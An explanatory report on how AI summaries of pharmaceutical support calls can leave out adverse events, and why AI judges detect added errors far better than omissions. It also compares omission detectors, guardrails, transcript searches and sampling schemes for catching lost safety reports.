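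All 98 notes had at least one discrepancy that could affect the patient's care or a reader's understanding of the case. Notes in a British collection averaged 10.7 of these discrepancies, and notes in an American one averaged 7.1. Missing facts were the most common problem, but some notes also recorded a guess as a diagnosis. One doctor had told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded the bruise as definite. Every note had a discrepancy partly because the AI auditor was strict and the British notes were short by design. Still, all 40 reference notes in Gupta and colleagues' study were also incomplete, so such notes are a poor standard for judging summaries.

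The team therefore built its answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain, with a supporting quote for each.
2. Three more AI checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivia or missing essentials, and for information that could not have come from the transcript.
3. A model corrected the clinician's note against the list, which produced the "complete" version. (Of the 98 corrected notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.)
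4. The researchers made a copy with one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered statement, and models from two companies checked the new omissions.

The first step worked well on 27 consultations that the team had written, where the model found 646 of the 650 facts on the writers' lists. It worked less well on real recordings of 57 British consultations, where the first version of the prompt produced 19 unusable lists, partly because the model turned garbled speech into definite facts. After several corrections, only four lists were unusable. Support calls would presumably cause similar problems.

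Deleting a fact was also difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact failed the checks. The team therefore included some pairs in which all or part of the fact remained elsewhere in the note. The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 298 contain an omission and 202 an added or altered statement. The main test used 495 of them, including 293 omissions.

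The researchers also wanted to grade each omission by severity, but AI models disagreed about what mattered. Two leading models from the same company graded 171 details and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team then wrote a rubric with three questions, to be asked in order:

- Would a competent doctor plausibly act differently because of the error, or does it create a safety risk? If so, it is critical.
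- If not, does it seriously weaken the note as a record? If so, it is "supporting".
- Anything else is peripheral.

With the rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. The models and the details changed along with the instructions, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. But agreement was still 0.50 to 0.56 in a comparison closer to the original one. An outside clinician also used the rubric to grade 12 findings from the scribe audit. Nine of the clinician's grades matched the models' grades, and the other three were one level away.

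### Good at additions, poor at omissions

The team tested eight versions of a judge. Each version checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and ran either once or eight times with the answers combined.

Each judge rated the flawed note and its complete twin separately. The main measure, called paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower rating, with ties counting as half:

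Paired discrimination = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The best of the eight AI judge designs rated the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same rating in 41%. Counting ties as half, it scored about 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. The other seven scored between 0.50 and 0.59. All eight did better on added or altered statements, scoring between 0.79 and 0.94. In a separate experiment, doctors caught omissions and other errors at similar rates, so the gap may be specific to AI judges.

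In practice, a judge sees only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its warnings were almost no evidence that a note had left something out.

### Rewording, voting and automatic prompt-writing

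The obvious remedies made little difference. Asking the judge to check completeness raised its paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average. Asking it for scores instead of yes-or-no answers raised it by about the same amount, and running the judge eight times raised it by slightly less.

The team also tested Composo's own commercial judge, whose prompt said omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. Even before that change, the judge flagged 12.1% of the complete notes, which is too many for most uses.

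The researchers then tried GEPA, a method in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt, keeping versions that score better. They used 45 consultations for learning, 20 for choosing between prompts, and 47 for a final test. The two winning prompts improved paired discrimination by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points on the 20 consultations. In the final test, one lost 2.3 points and the other gained 0.4, which is indistinguishable from no change. A company that tunes a checker on a few dozen calls could easily mistake similar gains for real improvement.

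In an earlier attempt, GEPA had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript before checking the note. It seemed useless at first, scoring 0.549 on omissions, but the judge had to answer almost immediately and had no room to write out the list. When the team later let the judge reason at length, the same prompt became the best detector in the study.

### Why a gap is hard to see

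*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why language models can miss omissions. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to connect each piece of text with relevant pieces elsewhere. A model can connect a wrong dose in the note with the dose in the transcript, but if the note leaves out a fall, it contains nothing about the fall for the model to connect.

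Researchers gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to identify what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had an average F1 score of 69.6%. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong into the poems, all three models they tested scored about 99.5%.

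The researchers then put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude's score rose from 35.7% to 64.9% on the computer code and from 73.5% to 87.4% on the poems. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. The marker isn't a practical remedy, because placing it requires already knowing where the omission is.

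The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite a long missing passage in one go, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it. That is discouraging for support calls, where a summary might leave out only one remark. Summaries are also harder to check than these documents because they rephrase the original. A simple program can find a missing line of a poem by comparing the two texts, but it can't tell whether a summary includes "unsteady since the new dose" in other words.

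### List the facts, then check each one

The Composo team's repair replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions about things that should be present. MED-OMIT, the scoring method from 2023, also starts from a list of facts, but it was designed to measure omissions and not to decide which notes need attention. The new pipeline works in five steps:

1. A model lists the clinically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per note.
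2. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the severity rubric, which leaves about 38.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact in full, in part or not at all.
4. It looks again for any fact it marked as absent.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

On the invented refill call, the list would ideally include "fell in the kitchen last week". The model would then only have to check for a fall in the summary, which doesn't mention one. If the first step misses the remark, the later steps can't recover it.

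GEPA's prompt gets a single model to do much the same work in one long answer. The system runs it three times and flags the note if at least two runs give it less than ten out of ten. The table compares both methods with three of the ordinary judges:

| Method | Paired discrimination, additions and changes | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
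|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithfulness only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge: faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Judge: faithfulness and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List-then-check pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

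The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, compared with about $0.05 for the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact. The single prompt gives only a score, so someone has to reread the whole conversation to find what was left out. The pipeline is also poor at detecting hallucinations, because an invented statement doesn't remove any real fact from the summary, so it would need a separate faithfulness check.

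Asking about each fact separately helps a judge detect omissions more than giving it a list of the facts. In one experiment, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for a single overall score. The judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79 on the same notes. The list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement.

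Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. Averaging the same verdicts caught only 7.6%, with a cut-off set to give the same 2.1% false-alarm rate on part of the test set. The average caught fewer because one missing fact in 38 barely changes it. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when lost events are rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 call summaries have lost an adverse event and the rest are complete. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would catch about seven of the 30 and raise about 270 false alarms. The single prompt would catch 11 and raise about 620.

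Omissions are even harder to detect in real summaries. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from its scribe audit, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit used a strict standard and rejected many arguable errors. When the team set a new cut-off for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A drug company would also have to set a cut-off using its own call summaries.

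Neither method reliably flagged a missing statement when the note repeated the fact elsewhere. In 57 of the test notes, the main statement of a fact was missing but a second one remained, usually under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. Leaving them unflagged is arguably correct if someone reads the whole record, but not if software later searches only one field.

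### Is the test circular?

The pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them, by listing the facts in a transcript and comparing them with a note. It also uses the same model to extract the facts. It might therefore do well on the test because both use the same definition of a fact.

The team replies that a simpler fact-checking method, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored 0.80 on omissions, as high as the pipeline's best run on the same notes. The extraction method had also recovered nearly all the facts that people had listed independently. A doctor on the team then reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor didn't know which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

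These replies make it unlikely that the improvement comes from one lucky prompt. They don't show that independent clinicians would consider the missing facts worth adding. The doctor was an author who had helped design the test, and in six of the ten cases the pipeline had identified the fact that the researchers had removed. The same doctor later graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, the doctor considered only one of them critical, and then six after seeing more context, although all ten seemed clinically relevant. The team acknowledges that it has no independently labelled set of omissions to test against.

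Composo sells AI evaluation tools and designed the pipeline, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a more elaborate check works. But some results are unflattering to the company. Its own commercial judge scored 0.52 on omissions, and the single prompt caught more omissions than the pipeline. The team has published the test set, called OmissionBench, along with its prompts and most of the judges' answers, so others can repeat the main experiments.

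### Other detectors

Three other systems differ mainly in whether and how they rate the importance of information. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents EmbedKDECheck, a system designed for hospitals that can't send records to outside AI companies. It doesn't rate importance. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate how important each sentence is. *OmitEHR* learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries.

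| System | Test material | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKDECheck | Synthetic French medical reports, half of the summaries made from reports with about half their sentences removed | Recall 88%, precision 93% | Runs on an ordinary processor with 2.4 GB of memory |
| CARE | Five sets of medical conversations, hospital records, scan reports and research articles | Found 89% to 92% of labelled omissions, while highlighting 26% to 72% of the source | About $0.87 per document for the longest records |
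| OmitEHR | AI summaries of 25 hospital stays | 5.6 omissions per summary confirmed by at least one of two clinicians, against 3.3 for a system that used a language model to rate importance | $0.03 to $0.13 per summary |

These results can't be ranked against each other because EmbedKDECheck classifies whole summaries, CARE highlights sentences in the source, and the OmitEHR figure counts confirmed suggestions but not the omissions the system missed.

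EmbedKDECheck converts each word into a position in a mathematical space, where words with related meanings lie close together. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill each part of that space:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here x is the position of a word from the source, the xᵢ are the positions of the summary's n words, and K is a bell-shaped curve that falls as the distance between x and xᵢ grows. If the density at a source word is low, the summary probably has nothing similar. The highest-scoring word determines the summary's score.

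The word "dizzy" would probably stand out against a summary about parcels, but a remark about a football match might too. The words "no side effects" are close to those in a complaint about side effects, so the method could treat the complaint as covered when the summary denies it. Oukelmoun and colleagues removed about half the sentences to make sure something important was missing, so their test was much easier than finding one missing remark.

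CARE has a model rate each source sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it. It highlights a sentence if the average importance and the average lack of coverage both exceed their thresholds. To set these thresholds, the system needs example documents with the omissions already labelled. It chooses thresholds that, with 95% confidence, miss on average no more than a chosen share of the omissions in each document. This limit was 15% in the main test.

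On medical conversations, CARE highlighted about 15 of 52 sentences and found 89% of the omissions. Roughly a third of the highlighted sentences were real omissions. For long hospital records, reviewers would still have to read about two-thirds of the text, so CARE would save little time. In a small study with three clinicians, the share of omissions flagged by either the clinician or CARE rose from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer.

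GPT-5 produced the labels, using one human-written summary per document as its guide to what mattered. With one clinician's labels instead, the average share of omissions missed in the conversations was 21%, above the 15% target, but with another clinician's labels it was 6.7%. The two clinicians presumably had different ideas of what a short note should include, and Bedi and colleagues had only 15 annotated conversations for comparing them.

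The 15% limit is also an average over all documents. If 1% of calls contain an adverse event, CARE could miss every one of them and still meet its target. A company could instead set the thresholds using only calls whose summaries left out an adverse event. It would need at least 19 such calls for a 15% limit and 299 for a 1% limit, by the calculation behind the rule of three, even if the system missed none of the events.

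OmitEHR used GPT-5-mini to label which of the 2.9 million sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital stays the clinicians' summaries covered, then trained a small model to predict those labels. For a new stay, the small model picks the 100 sentences it ranks as most important, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. Because the number of checks is fixed, a longer record takes little more computation.

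Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of the 25 summaries. On average, both confirmed the same 2.8 suggestions per summary, compared with 0.7 from the system that used a language model to judge importance. The difference between 5.6 and 2.8 shows how often the clinicians disagreed. OmitEHR probably missed many omissions, because the top 100 sentences contained only about half of those labeled important, but the study doesn't show how many.

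### Would a minor side effect count as important?

Another AI model probably won't detect what a summary left out unless a company changes which omissions count as important. The Composo rubric puts an "omitted secondary symptom that neither supports nor threatens the diagnosis" in its middle grade. A mild headache that went away after two days would probably get that grade, and the pipeline flags only missing critical facts. The fall mentioned in the refill call is more likely to be flagged, because a doctor might lower the dose after hearing about it.

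Flagging middle-grade facts too would raise the share of omissions caught from 24.6% to 59.0%, but would also raise the false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 35.7%, because good clinical notes routinely leave such facts out. A drug-safety version would need to separate the headache from other middle-grade facts, such as the patient's occupation, which a doctor may value about as much but a company seldom has to report.

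OmitEHR would probably have a similar bias. A hospital summary explains why the patient was admitted and what happened next, so an itch that needed no treatment is easy to leave out. A model trained on thousands of such summaries would learn to rank itches low. It could still rank a serious reaction that prolonged the stay highly, since clinicians usually record those.

A model could also study drug companies' past support calls and the case reports that came from them, and learn which remarks led to a report. But it would treat every event that staff overlooked, such as the 459 unreported ones in IQVIA's case study, as an example of something unimportant.

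The reporting rules already list what a company has to collect, so it may be better to use that list than to have a model learn which facts are important. The first step of a list-then-check system could extract every adverse event, pregnancy, overdose, medication error and complaint that a medicine isn't working, however minor, and treat them all as critical. Most calls would then have an empty list, which should reduce false alarms. Models are also fairly good at finding adverse events when a prompt asks for them. Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on call summaries. The hardest cases would still be remarks like "not been right since the new box", which the extraction step might not recognise as adverse events.

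### Do the results apply to stronger models?

Most of the August results come from one GPT-family model that had to answer without extended reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens. The researchers chose these settings to match the cost and speed of routine checks. These results therefore can't show what the best available models could do with more time.

When the team allowed a plain judge up to 12,000 tokens and a high level of reasoning, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Another judge, with a carefully written prompt and eight worked examples, hardly improved. When the plain judge's prompt also included the pipeline's list of facts, the judge reached 0.70, still below the simpler pipeline's 0.79. More reasoning also improved detection of added and altered statements, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions didn't close. For facts restated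 elsewhere in the note, discrimination stayed close to chance.

A Gemini model did better on single notes than any of the eight GPT designs. With a plain prompt that asked about completeness, it flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. But it had more room to reason, because Google's service doesn't let users turn reasoning off. It was still much better at finding additions and changes than omissions.

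Other research also suggests that a better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *AbsenceBench*, letting models reason improved their scores by only 7.9% on average, and they often wrote several times as much text as the original document. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested AI reviewers on lists of acceptable answers, some with missing or wrong entries. Small models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For leading models the ratio was only about 1.4 to 1.5, but mainly because they suggested additions more readily, not because they were better at finding the specific missing entries.

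Stronger models have come out since the August tests and would probably catch more omissions, especially if they list the facts without being told to. OmissionBench is public, so anyone can check this. At the August price of about five cents per note, running a new model once on all 607 notes in the main test would cost around $30.

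## How can a reporting process keep an event that the summary leaves out?

A reporting process can keep an event that the summary leaves out if the event also reaches the safety team by another route. The most direct route is a program that searches the full transcript without using the summary. Having people check summaries helps much less, because a summary with a missing event can read like a complete one. Most measurements of these safeguards come from medical records and messages, so the figures for support calls below are worked examples.

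### How many omissions do people notice?

Reviewers miss many errors even with the source in front of them. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts had planted errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

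PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. AI judges, by contrast, are much worse at catching omissions than wrong statements. With only four planted errors, the comparison between the two kinds is weak, but the small number less easily explains the low overall catch rate.

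Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In their experiment, more than one draft in five had an error. If 30 of 10,000 call summaries omit an adverse event, a reviewer will read more than 300 sound summaries for each bad one. However, drug-safety reviewers are trained to look for adverse events, while the doctors had to watch for any kind of mistake.

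Other studies have found higher catch rates on easier tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2026 study in which 12 radiologists caught an average of 62% of missing words in reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Those omissions could be detected from the report alone. The three clinicians who tested CARE, an omission detector, found about half of the omissions without its help, but they had the source beside the summary and were told to look for missing information. Bedi and colleagues report that all three found more omissions themselves when CARE flagged sentences for them, although they highlighted only 52% of the flagged sentences.

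### What a link to the transcript changes

Suppose two people call about a refill on the same day and only one mentions a fall. If the AI leaves out the fall, the two summaries may be identical, and a reader could not tell from them which call contained the adverse event.

*Regulating the drafting fiction* describes how official guidance on AI scribes relies heavily on clinicians to verify the notes. A clinician can compare the note with their memory of the consultation, but a safety reviewer wasn't on the call. The support agent was, and could check the summary before closing the enquiry, but an agent who didn't recognise the dizziness as an adverse event probably won't notice that it is missing.

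Linking a summary to its source lets a reviewer check one against the other. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the doctor-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. After the pilot, the hospital linked every fact in an AI summary to the original clinical note.

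Such links help with invented or distorted facts, but an omitted fact has no sentence in the summary to link. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that staff rated AI summaries for 62 patients. They gave 85% of the summaries high scores for citing their sources, but rated 45% negatively for leaving out pertinent information.

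Links from the transcript to the summary would be more useful. Software could highlight every passage that the summary doesn't draw on. On the refill call, the highlights would include the dizziness and the fall, along with any small talk. The reviewer would still have to open the transcript and read the highlights, which is hard to justify for thousands of routine calls unless something has already flagged the suspicious ones.

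### Searching the transcript separately

In parallel screening, one program summarises the transcript while another searches it for adverse events and special situations. The call goes to the safety team if either program finds one. The search can catch an aside that the summary dropped, because it is prompted to look for safety information and doesn't have to be brief. It can't recover words that speech recognition got wrong, and it may not recognise a remark such as "not been right since the new box".

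The search should send the reviewer the relevant passage of the conversation along with the flag. A reviewer who checks the flag against only the summary will not find the event and may dismiss a correct flag.

The cost depends mainly on false alarms. Take the approximate rates from the hospital study of cancer care, a sensitivity (recall) of 95% and a specificity of 94%, which means a false-alarm rate of 6%. If 1% of 10,000 calls contain an event:

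- Events found: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Events missed: 100 − 95 = 5
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.06 = 594
- Calls to review: 95 + 594 = 689

About one flagged call in seven contains an event. At ten minutes a call, listening to all 689 flagged calls would take about 115 hours, compared with nearly 1,670 hours for the full 10,000. If 3% of calls contained an event, as in IQVIA's case study, the search would flag 867 calls and a third of them would contain an event, but it would miss 15 events instead of five.

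If reviewers then recognise 90% of the 95 events, about 86 of the original 100 go forward. Evidence on this kind of assisted review is encouraging, although it comes from hospital notes. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) tested a system that helps people find immune-related skin reactions in clinical notes. Compared with unassisted review, the system raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.88 and halved review time. Agreement between reviewers (kappa) rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

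A word list could catch some of what the AI search misses. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026), which used AI to extract adverse events, found that the AI's most common error was missing events, and suggests combining AI with dictionaries or fixed rules. A list that contains "dizzy" will find the word every time it appears in the transcript, however casually the caller says it, but it will also flag a caller who says she isn't dizzy.

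### When both routes miss the same event

Suppose 12.5% of events fail to reach the safety team through the summary, as in the earlier example of a chain of summaries, and the transcript search misses 10%. If the two sets of errors are independent, the share that both routes miss is

0.125 × 0.10 = 0.0125, or 1.25%

That is 12 or 13 events in 1,000. Without independence, the second number has to be the search's miss rate among the events that the summary has already lost, which may be much higher than 10%:

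| Share of the summary's lost events that the search also misses | Share lost by both routes | Lost per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1.25% | 12 or 13 |
| 40% | 5% | 50 |
| 80% (the most overlap possible) | 10% | 100 |

The two routes often share a transcript. If speech recognition loses 3% of events, as in the earlier chain, neither the summary nor the search can recover them, so the two routes together miss at least 3%. If their remaining errors are independent, they miss about 3.7% in total, three times the simple estimate.

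The summary and the transcript search may also rely on the same model. Using different companies' models for the two should help, but perhaps less than expected. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a system that looks for omissions by listing facts and then checking the notes for them. When a different model checked the notes against the same list, the system caught 22.1% of the notes with an omission, up from 20.6%. With either model, it caught none of the 33 omissions where the note repeated the fact elsewhere. The similar totals don't prove that both models missed the same notes, but changing the model in the last step can't restore a fact that an earlier step lost.

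Even unrelated systems would miss some of the same events, because some wording is hard for almost any method. "I had a convulsion after the injection" is easier to detect than a mumbled remark about feeling odd.

A company might try to estimate the shared misses from how often the two routes agree, as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. This can be badly misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 events, of which the summary keeps 875, the search finds 900 and both routes miss 50. Then 825 events appear in both sets, and the standard formula gives a total of

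875 × 900 ÷ 825 ≈ 955

Together, the two routes have found 950 different events, so the company would conclude that about five were missing when the real number is 50. The company would discover the error only if people listened to calls that neither route flagged.

### Extracting safety details before summarising

The AI could also list any symptoms, doses, dates, pregnancies and other safety-relevant details before it writes the summary. This can keep the dizziness from being left out to make room for the parcel. Earlier studies had mixed results. Listing general facts first increased omissions in one study of consultations, but extracting adverse events first improved summaries of cancer-forum posts.

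The list should go directly to the safety team or into its own field in the record. If it serves only as input for the summary, the AI can still leave the event out. The summariser should also get the full transcript, because with only the list it would miss any event the list missed. It might also turn an empty list into "no side effects", when an empty list means only that the program didn't find any.

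### Keeping the recording and asking the patient

Keeping the recording lets reviewers correct an omission later, though someone first has to notice it. A company that deletes the audio once it has a transcript makes speech-recognition errors permanent. Recordings contain private health information, so the company has to control access to them and decide how long to keep them.

An audit trail also needs to go back to the original conversation. Mills reports that GSK's drug-safety applications include trails that let people reconstruct how staff and software handled information and reached decisions. If the trail for a support call began with a summary that left out a fall, reviewers could see who closed the case and when, but not that the caller had mentioned falling.

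Unlike the other safeguards, a direct question can bring out events that the patient would never have mentioned. Before ending the refill call, the agent could ask, "Have you had any new symptoms, injuries or other health problems since your dose changed?" The caller would then report her fall in answer to a question instead of as an aside, and the agent could find out whether she had hit her head. If the question adds 20 seconds to each call, 10,000 calls would take about 56 more hours, less than half the time needed to listen to the 689 flagged calls. Agents would also need time to deal with the additional events.

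Patients may still say no because they don't connect a fall with a medicine, and a general question about symptoms won't reliably prompt them to mention a pregnancy. The summary could also leave out their answer. To avoid false reassurance, the record should include "none reported" only if the agent asked and the patient said no.

An AI agent may need a fixed instruction to ask follow-up questions. In a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, AI-drafted replies frequently skipped them, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. AI can also remind a person to ask about missed topics, such as risk assessment. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes these prompts as a potential safety net, but this reflects participants' views rather than a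 measured fall in omissions.

### Which guardrails can catch an omission?

Guardrails are automatic checks on what goes into a language model or comes out of it. The best-developed example for pharmacovigilance comes from Hakim, Painter and colleagues at GSK and Harvard, who used AI to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives. They described the work in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), which *Scientific Reports* published in 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

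The model was an older one that the team had trained further on case reports and general translations. In a review of 210 narratives, experts found a wrong or missing adverse event or outcome in 66% or 71%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. Three guardrails run in order:

1. **Reject anomalous documents.** The system converts each incoming document into a position in a mathematical space and measures its distance from known case reports. If the distance is too great, the system discards the document or flags it for a person.
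2. **Compare drug and event names.** The system looks up terms from GSK's drug dictionary and MedDRA, the standard dictionary of medical terms for drug regulation, in both the source and the narrative. If a term appears in only one of them, the case goes for correction.
3. **Show uncertainty.** As the model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The system measures how widely these probabilities are spread and highlights the places where the model was least certain.

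The first guardrail can't detect an omission because it doesn't check the output, and it might cause one on support calls. A refill call with one sentence about dizziness looks little like a case report, so a system that automatically discards unusual documents could discard it. In the test, the guardrail scored 0.80 at distinguishing case reports from 25 other texts, including Wikipedia articles and fake reports, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is too low to justify discarding calls that no person has reviewed.

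The second guardrail can catch an omission because it checks for event terms that appear only in the Japanese source, which may have been omitted, as well as terms that appear only in the English narrative, which may have been invented. In a random sample of 20 cases, the guardrail caught every drug name the model had invented, but the test didn't measure omitted events. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, the true miss rate for those names could still be as high as 14%.

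Event names were harder to match than drug names. Hakim and colleagues found many unmatched events even in the human translations, possibly because event names contain more ordinary words. The guardrail used about 28,000 of MedDRA's preferred terms, which include "dizziness" and "fall", so it might miss "a bit dizzy" and "fell over" unless the company added patients' everyday expressions to the dictionary. It would also need to recognise denials, or it would treat "no headaches" as a headache that the summary had left out.

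The third guardrail can highlight only words the model has written, so it can't show that a fall is missing. Unexpectedly, the more accurate narratives also tended to have higher uncertainty scores. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overconfident in cases it got wrong. A reviewer who skipped the unhighlighted passages could therefore miss errors.

### Sampling the calls marked "no event"

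People have to listen to a random sample of the calls marked "no event" to estimate how many events the whole process misses. In the example of 10,000 calls, the search leaves 9,311 unflagged, including the five with missed events. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 15% chance of including any of those five.

Even if reviewers found no events in those 300 calls, up to 1% of the unflagged calls could still contain events, by the rule of three. That would be about 93 missed events, almost as many as the 95 the search found, so the company couldn't rule out that the search's sensitivity was about 50%.

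To show that no more than about ten events are missing, the company would need a much larger sample. If f is the share of unflagged calls in the sample, the chance of missing all ten is roughly

(1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05

This gives f ≈ 0.26, or about 2,400 calls and 400 hours of listening, and reviewers would have to find no events in those calls. A company could instead listen to 200 calls a month for a year. This would give a similar limit on the share of unflagged calls with an event, if the system and the types of calls stayed the same. The company could also sample some groups more heavily, such as callers with a recent dose change, and weight each missed event by the number of calls it represents.

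The reviewers should listen to the recordings before they see the summary or the software's verdict. If they notice only half of the events they hear, the real number of misses will be about twice the estimate. Sampling directly recovers very few lost events, but finding one missed remark can lead to a search for similar wording in older calls, which may recover others.

### Retesting after a change

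A new model, prompt or speech-recognition system can make earlier test results invalid, and so can a change in the calls, such as a new medicine or agents who ask different questions. Samples of "no event" calls taken before the change may hide a recent problem if a company combines them with newer samples.

A small change to an AI judge's instructions can greatly change what it flags. In one experiment, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a judge on 300 medical texts, then asked it to check completeness as well as accuracy. With the new prompt, the judge flagged 96.8% of the texts that contained an error, up from 87.8%, but false alarms also rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. It was no better overall at telling good texts from bad, though a team that looked only at the errors caught would have thought the new prompt was an improvement.

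A checker may also need a new cut-off when the summariser changes. In the same study, the best single prompt, used with its original cut-off, had a false-alarm rate of 30% to 71% on real notes, depending on which of the three scribe products wrote them.

The best way to retest is to run the old and new versions on the same calls with known events. Even 300 events may not be enough to show that a new version is worse. Suppose the old version misses six events and the new one misses 12, including three that the old one also missed. The new version has then lost nine events that the old one kept and kept three that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. The company should examine the nine newly lost events whether or not the difference is statistically significant, because they may have something in common,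 such as coming from callers who had just changed dose.

Each test also needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same input. In the August study, three runs of one judge on identical notes produced omission scores from 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Some of the test calls should stay hidden from the people who write the prompts, so that they don't tune the system to the test.

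### Is less human review safe?

The case for less human review is strong when people spend most of their time on calls without adverse events. Glaser and colleagues argue that AI can reduce the manual work of searching scientific literature, and the skin-reaction study suggests that AI can make reviewers both faster and more accurate. Screening could also help reviewers stay alert, because about one in seven flagged calls contains an adverse event, compared with one in 100 of all calls.

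Many of the errors reviewers look for may also be harmless to patients. In a ten-week hospital trial reported by TechTarget, doctors gave safety feedback on 100 AI summaries. They judged that about 88% had no potential for harm if left unedited. They considered one summary likely to cause moderate harm, but an investigation found that it posed no risk. However, the doctors noted omissions in 25% of the summaries, and a drug company might not consider all of those omissions harmless.

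The main argument against cutting review is that review may be the only check that can reveal the events the AI misses. Those lost events are harder to measure than the work saved. Mills reports that Cognizant's targets for drug-safety automation include halving case processing time, cutting the time from a possible safety signal to a decision by 40%, and over 90% consistency in quality control. None of the targets in the article limits how many events the process may miss.

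Kim and colleagues consider narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as detecting labelling errors, more practical for now than fully autonomous pharmacovigilance. Finding possible adverse events in a transcript is one such task, because a person can check each event against the recording. Concluding that a call contains no event is much harder to check, so it is unwise to leave that decision entirely to AI without regular sampling.

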